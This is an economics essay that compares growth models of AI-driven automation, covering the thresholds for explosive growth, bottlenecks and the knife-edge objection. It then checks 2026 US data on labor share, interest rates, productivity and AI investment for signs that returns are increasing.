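Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the paper, list the information one needs to tell whether growth explodes: labor's share of income today, how fast returns diminish in each field of research, and the fraction of tasks that AI performs in each sector. A simplified model shows how these fit together. Let f be the fraction of workers' tasks that AI has taken over in a sector. With a constant population, growth explodes if

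f(goods) + r(software) × f(software) + r(hardware) × f(hardware) + (r(other)/labor's share) × f(other research) > 1

Each term measures how much a 1% rise in the effective number of AI workers eventually raises that number again through one sector's feedback loop. In goods production, 1% more AI workers add f% to the labor supply. Once investment has caught up, output is f% higher and pays for f% more chips. In hardware research, the same increase adds f% to research effort, which improves chips by r × f%.

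The estimates given earlier suggest an r of about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for the economy as a whole. With labor's share at 0.7, the weights on the four fractions add up to about 7.5. If AI takes over the same fraction of tasks everywhere, the threshold is 1/7.5, or 13%.

Davidson and colleagues' full calibration also gives 13%. The match is partly luck, because automating a hardware research task counts about ten times as much as automating a goods production task in their version, but five times as much in the simplified one. They also find that growth rises steeply near the threshold, with automation of 8% of tasks enough to double the long-run growth rate of output.

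The threshold is low mainly because of hardware. Removing the hardware term from the simplified model raises the threshold to 41% of tasks automated by AI, and removing the software term as well raises it to 69%. The r of 5 comes from half a century of engineers fitting more transistors onto chips. If chip design is running out of easy improvements, the threshold is well above 13%.

The same condition explains the simulation in which output becomes infinite within six years. Fully automating software research adds software's full r to the sum, and automating 5% of tasks elsewhere adds about a third. The sum therefore reaches one only if software's r is at least about two thirds. Most estimates from individual fields exceed that, but the lowest estimate for small language models does not.

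All these thresholds rely on a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, so enough AI work can make up for any shortage of human work. Davidson and colleagues state this limitation and consider bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI. With an elasticity below 1, each additional AI worker would contribute less and the growth that AI produced would fade, which the six-year simulation leaves out.

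In the working paper, they also examine an economy with bottlenecks and conclude that explosive growth is still possible if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's equations give an idea of the necessary speed. When people's share of income is constant,

growth of output per person = people's own improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)

if there are no other sources of productivity growth. Suppose σ is 0.3 and people improve by 0.5% a year. For output per person to grow by 30% a year, firms would have to automate about a sixth of the remaining human tasks every year, roughly ten times the historical rate. After ten years, people would do about 3% of all tasks instead of 19%. That would be an extraordinary pace, but an AI system that could learn almost any job might achieve it.

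### Why the two models disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the elasticity of substitution. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at 13% of the tasks that workers do, which account for about 9% of GDP. With an elasticity of 1, output would be infinite, but with Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, the direct gain would be about 4%.

The models also treat automation differently. Davidson and colleagues ask what would happen if AI could do a given fraction of tasks, and their main results do not depend on when AI reaches that point. Jones and Tonetti derive the timing from the relative cost of machines and people, so automation is gradual in their model unless machines start to improve much faster. Believing that AI will soon do 13% of tasks is not a reason to reject Jones and Tonetti's projections, because they assume that machines already do 81%. The two percentages are not comparable,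 since the 81% includes work that ordinary machines took over decades ago.

The two models also treat research differently. Jones and Tonetti have a single stock of ideas, so fast progress in chips cannot make up for slow progress elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues let the fastest-improving field drive the others. This is an advantage of their model, because AI systems depend heavily on chips and software. But these fields have their full effect only if slower ones do not hold them back. Better chip designs, for example, are of little use until factories exist to make them.

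Estimates of how easily capital substitutes for labor support Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, so the 13% threshold should not be used as a forecast. Their projections are less convincing on the speed of automation, which they take from a period before general-purpose AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to different views on bottlenecks. In the paper accompanying the May talk, Jones writes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Davidson and colleagues could accept this and still expect growth to accelerate soon.

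The effect of bottlenecks also depends on which tasks still need humans. Jones and Tonetti's examples include calming a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sports and rewiring a renovated building. In their model, the same output is used for consumption, investment and research, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers slows the construction of robots. A real robot factory does not need kindergarten teachers, though it may need electricians. Bayesian Investor similarly argues that industry will be able to expand without whatever work resists automation.

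If machines could do all the work of building machines and doing research, that part of the economy would keep a β near 1 and continue to accelerate. Consumers would still face the bottleneck. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a tenth of their spending on human services, cheaper machine-made goods could make them at most ten times better off, however many factories there were. The capital stock could then grow explosively while living standards rose much more slowly. This would require an unusually clean division between the two kinds of work, and neither paper estimates how close an automated economy would come to it.

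### The knife-edge objection

Growth models have a reputation for depending on exact parameter values. For example, with A fixed, an automated economy grows at a constant rate only if β is exactly 1. Economists call such a value a knife edge and distrust theories that need one, because nothing ensures that a real economy will have it.

Many combinations of β and r add up to more than 1, so accelerating growth does not require an exact value. Even the lowest estimates of r for the whole economy are several times the 0.05 needed to offset land's share of income if machines do all the work. This is a good answer to the objection for a fully automated economy, where we should expect growth to accelerate and constant growth is the special case.

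The result is weaker when people still do essential work, because β then changes as the economy grows. In the worked example, β + r starts at 1.22, well within the range, but falls below 1 after machine output doubles twice. Only continued automation could keep it within the range.

An economy above the threshold may also accelerate slowly. In Jones and Tonetti's model, with a population that grows by 1% a year, long-run growth in income per person is 9% a year if Φ is 0.90, 19% if it is 0.95 and 99% if it is 0.99. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, but the paths hardly differ for decades. Φ fell from above 1 in the January version of their paper to just below 1 in the March version, and the projected gain by 2060 fell only from 19% to 13%. In a simple approximation from the paper's appendix, an economy that starts with 2% growth and a Φ of 1.05 takes 1,000 years to reach infinite output. Davidson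 and colleagues also note that an economy close to their threshold could take many decades to diverge.

The result holds across a wide range of parameter values only if the equations still apply. The r of 0.32 comes from a period in which American research effort rose 23-fold over about 85 years. On a growth path that starts at a growth rate of 0.32 a year with an e of 0.32, the capital stock rises 23-fold in about six years. If research grows with capital, research effort would then move beyond the range of the data behind r, after growing more than ten times as fast as it did in that period.

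Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies this criticism to the number of researchers, because standard models set no limit on how many can usefully work at once. The essay still concludes that automating research would probably cause a technological explosion.

Projections of slow growth are also extrapolations. Jones and Tonetti extend the trend from seven decades of automation into the second half of this century, with the same elasticity and a fixed list of tasks. In their data, no earlier kind of machine has taken over the tasks that people still do, so it is reasonable to expect slow progress from more machines of those kinds. Neither the history of automation nor estimates of r show how quickly a different kind of machine, one that can learn new work the way a person does, could take over the remaining tasks.

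## Checking whether increasing returns have begun

Increasing returns would eventually appear in ordinary statistics, because productivity would grow faster as capital accumulated. In late 2026, workers in the United States receive a record-low share of output and investment in computers is booming, but output per hour is growing at roughly its average rate since the 1940s.

### A large effect in a small sector

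Returns could already be increasing within the AI industry with little effect on the whole economy. Suppose AI computing makes up 2% of the cost of all inputs, and that c, the gain from training once and running many copies, is 1. Doubling the chips then quadruples the amount of AI work. But AI work has an exponent of only 0.02 in total output, so output is multiplied by 4^0.02, a rise of about 2.8%. Half of this is the direct effect of more chips, and the other half is a 1.4% rise in A. The AI industry's increasing returns add only 0.02 to β + r for the economy as a whole.

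A 1.4% rise in A would be easier to notice the faster the chips double. If doubling took three years, it would add about half a percentage point a year to the growth of A, which is easy to miss in noisy data. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a single revision raised one quarter's annualized growth in output per hour by 1.3 points. But if AI capital doubled every ten months, as the stock of Nvidia chips has, A would grow by an extra 1.7 points a year, which would be hard to overlook. If no such jump appears, AI's share of inputs may be well below 2%, c may be well below 1, or many of the chips may be training models that have not yet earned anything. Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the US national accounts have no line for AI, which makes it hard to tell which explanation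 is right.

### Nordhaus's tests and the Stanford tracker

In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus asked whether growth was approaching a singularity, a boundary beyond which improvements in computing would make it rise rapidly. Nordhaus proposed six signs to look for:

- capital substitutes easily for labor
- productivity growth rises
- capital's share of income rises
- the ratio of capital to output rises
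- information technology makes up more of the capital stock
- more productivity growth escapes the official accounts

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Trammell later updated the tests, added a few similar variables, and told Epoch AI that they were all as flat as before.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Transformation Tracker*, which Trammell helps to run, keeps three of the six signs and adds others. One of the signs it drops is the ratio of capital to output, because the lab thinks the ratio could move either way. The production function for a fully automated economy supports this decision. If output is A × K, the ratio is 1/A, so increasing returns would make it fall.

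| Rating on July 1, 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing and communications as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of A and of output per hour; capital's share of the price of electronics, counting suppliers; the highest such share in any industry; growth in energy use |

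From these ratings, the most recent, the lab concludes that there is "no decisive evidence of transformation at present."

The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997, and simulates later years as if the trend had stopped at its 2010 level. A reading at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th counts as mild. An indicator that has risen steadily since the 1990s can therefore get a strong rating without any recent change, and both strong indicators are continuing old upward trends. The lab chose this method because it considers a persistent trend to be evidence, but a trend that began decades before generative AI may have nothing to do with it.

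Trammell himself objects that such tests can come very late, because they detect the change rather than forecast it. If AI transforms software research first and the physical economy only later, most of these indicators will stay flat until the change is well under way.

### Capital's share of income

Trammell and Korinek consider a falling labor share one of the most robust consequences of full automation. Capital's share of income is also the closest measure of β, because in a competitive market each input's share equals its exponent in the production function.

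According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers received 52.7% of the output of American nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The other 47.3% includes land rents and monopoly profits, so it overstates β. Even if β were 0.473 and machines did all the research, adding an r of 0.32 would bring the sum to only 0.79, well short of 1.

Automation is only one possible reason for the record. Over the past year, nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output rose by 18.7%, while their labor costs per unit fell by 0.8%. Profits can rise like this because machines have replaced workers, competition has weakened, or demand is strong. Changes in accounting methods can also make the labor share appear to fall. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, one speaker cites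 a paper that found the labor share has not fallen at all if accounting methods are held constant.

Automation can also spread without raising capital's share much, since that share settles at only 0.36 in Jones and Tonetti's model. A low share is therefore weak evidence about how many tasks machines perform, but it is still a good reason to think β is far from 1.

### Tracing a dollar through the supply chain

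A company's accounts can make production look more automated than it is. Trammell's example is a $5 cup of coffee, of which $1 goes to the café's workers, $1 to its owners and $3 to suppliers. The $3 does not appear as wages in the café's accounts, although part of it pays farm workers and truck drivers. The network-adjusted capital share is calculated by tracing each payment back through the supply chain until all of it has gone to labor or capital, ignoring taxes. If half of the $3 goes to capital, capital receives $2.50 of the $5, an adjusted share of 50%.

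For a whole economy, one can calculate these shares from the same kind of input-output tables that Binder used. If v lists the share of revenue that each industry pays directly to capital, and M is the table of what industries buy from one another, the adjusted shares n satisfy

n = v + nM

The term nM adds the capital that suppliers contribute, including the suppliers' own suppliers.

Full automation would push this share to 100%. If that happened for chips or robots, machines could keep making them without human labor. Trammell thinks the measure could give early warning, because the semiconductor supply chain might become fully automated before most of the economy does.

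So far Trammell has found the shares almost completely flat for every good. The share for semiconductors is about half, as it always has been, but this figure is out of date because the tables that list semiconductors separately appear only every five years. For electronics as a whole, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds the share flat or slightly falling. The highest share in any industry is below the peak it reached earlier this century.

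A rise in the next semiconductor figure would be hard to interpret. If a shortage lets chip companies charge more, their owners receive a larger share of each dollar even if the factories employ as many people as before. The American figures could also miss more advanced automation in other countries, and Trammell mentions Japan as one to watch.

### Computing's share of research costs

Capital's share of research costs, κ, should rise as AI takes over research. Estimates exist for particular fields and companies, but there is no current figure for all research. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues explain that the national accounts include AI in broader categories, such as software, computing equipment and data, rather than listing it separately.

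The Stanford lab's closest substitutes describe the capital stock rather than research budgets. Computing and communications equipment has regained the share of business equipment that it had in the early 2000s, and software is growing relative to R&D. Growth did not take off when the equipment share reached this level after the internet boom, so its recovery alone does not show that increasing returns have begun.

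Both measures value equipment and software at current cost, so price changes can also distort them. The New York Fed (2026) reports that demand from AI has been pushing up prices, including those of memory chips, for two years. More expensive chips raise computing's share of the capital stock even if nobody does more research with them. A better test would be the share of working research budgets spent on computing in fields outside AI, such as chemistry or crop science, with chip prices held constant.

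### Real interest rates

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. In the Ramsey model of saving, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

ρ + η × growth rate of consumption

The real rate would be 58% a year with the values that fit Binder's baseline (a ρ of 0.10, an η of 1.5 and growth of 0.32 a year).

The actual rate is high by recent standards but far below that. Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 2.91% on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The yield on ordinary ten-year bonds rose by 0.90 percentage points over the past year, and Vizer's *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (2026) attributes the whole increase to the real yield. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) found in September that the increase since February was mostly real. If the whole 0.90-point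 increase came from expectations of faster growth, an η between 1 and 2 would mean that investors expect growth to be 0.45 to 0.9 points a year higher over the next decade. That would be a large change for a rich country, but a small fraction of what explosive growth would require.

The true change in expectations is probably smaller, because the boom raises interest rates in other ways. Brainard (2025), in *Artificial intelligence structural shifts and monetary policy*, argues that AI companies' demand for capital raises financing costs for everyone else. This happens whether or not the AI companies' investments pay off. The central bank also raises rates when spending is high. Furman's simulation in *What If?* puts the Federal Reserve's policy rate about 0.35 percentage points higher because of data centers and the stock market gains that came with them.

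The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's change of rating is also weak evidence. *The Takeoff Tracker* rated interest rates as neutral evidence in an earlier version and as mild evidence in the July version, but the accompanying description is the same in both. Real yields also jumped from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days in November, and investors are unlikely to have changed their minds about the next decade of growth so quickly.

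### Productivity growth

The most direct of these tests is whether productivity growth rises along with capital, because this test concerns both r and β. Output per hour grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2 |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5 |
| 2019 to 2026 | 2.3 |

Growth in output per hour has recovered from a weak decade, but only to its long-run average. It reached an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. In manufacturing, which would have to expand rapidly in an industrial explosion, output per hour fell by 0.1% over the year. Output per hour also rises when workers get more machines, so it is an imperfect guide to A. The Stanford lab found no break in the growth of A by July.

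Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, believes that a productivity liftoff has begun (Ma, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, February 2026). He argues from a "J-curve", in which measured productivity suffers while companies reorganize around a new technology and benefits later. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, initially saw no effect in the aggregate data but changed this view in March after a large upward revision. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that information-sector productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived.

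The evidence for a large effect on the whole economy is weaker. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect has been small and that the causes of the recent pickup mostly predate generative AI. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that the industries contributing least to productivity growth since 2022, which make up about 64% of the economy, added nothing on balance. Industries that use more AI improved faster, but this explained little of the overall pickup. Syverson (2026) found a similar link between AI use and productivity gains across sectors, but could not clearly rule out chance.

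These findings are compatible with an early AI effect in a few industries, where one would expect it to start. But even a proven effect would not establish increasing returns, because any useful new tool raises productivity while companies are adopting it. With increasing returns, productivity growth would keep speeding up after most companies had adopted AI, as long as the stock of machines continued to grow.

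Official figures may also miss part of the gain. In an August report, Epoch AI estimated that US statistics leave out most of the income Nvidia generates there, which lowers measured GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Adding that back would leave productivity growth within its normal range. But by 2028 the gap could widen to 2 percentage points, enough to hide a real acceleration.

### Why the investment boom is not evidence

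Output and AI capital are now rising together, as they would under increasing returns, but this can happen without a rise in A. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter while investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. GDP includes the cost of building a data center even if the building never does any useful work, and construction crews and domestic suppliers raise output further when they spend what they earn.

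*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the size of these demand effects. Spending on data centers and their equipment has reached about 2.5% of GDP, 1.3 points above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that three quarters of the extra spending goes to imports, which add to investment but not to American output. The buildout has therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of higher share prices. These estimates exclude any productivity gains, and Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large." The model tends to produce small responses, so the true demand effect may be larger.

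Demand effects also disappear when the spending stops. Furman estimates that if the boom ended and the stock market gains were lost, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter point lower in the year after. Companies would mostly keep what they had learned from research or practice. A slump in AI investment would therefore help economists tell whether the boom had raised A, although it would hurt the economy.

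The pattern of investment also differs from what rapid industrial growth would need. In Binder's calculations, construction and machinery make up a far larger share of output in the fastest-growing economy than they do today. Yet private investment in everything except computers, communications equipment and data centers has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and factory construction fell by 22% over the past year.

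Companies' investment does show what they expect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter) starts from the fact that the five largest American technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their spending. In the paper's model, the planned investment makes sense if a boom would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. If that sector accounted for 2% of the economy's inputs, this gain would raise total output by about 2%.
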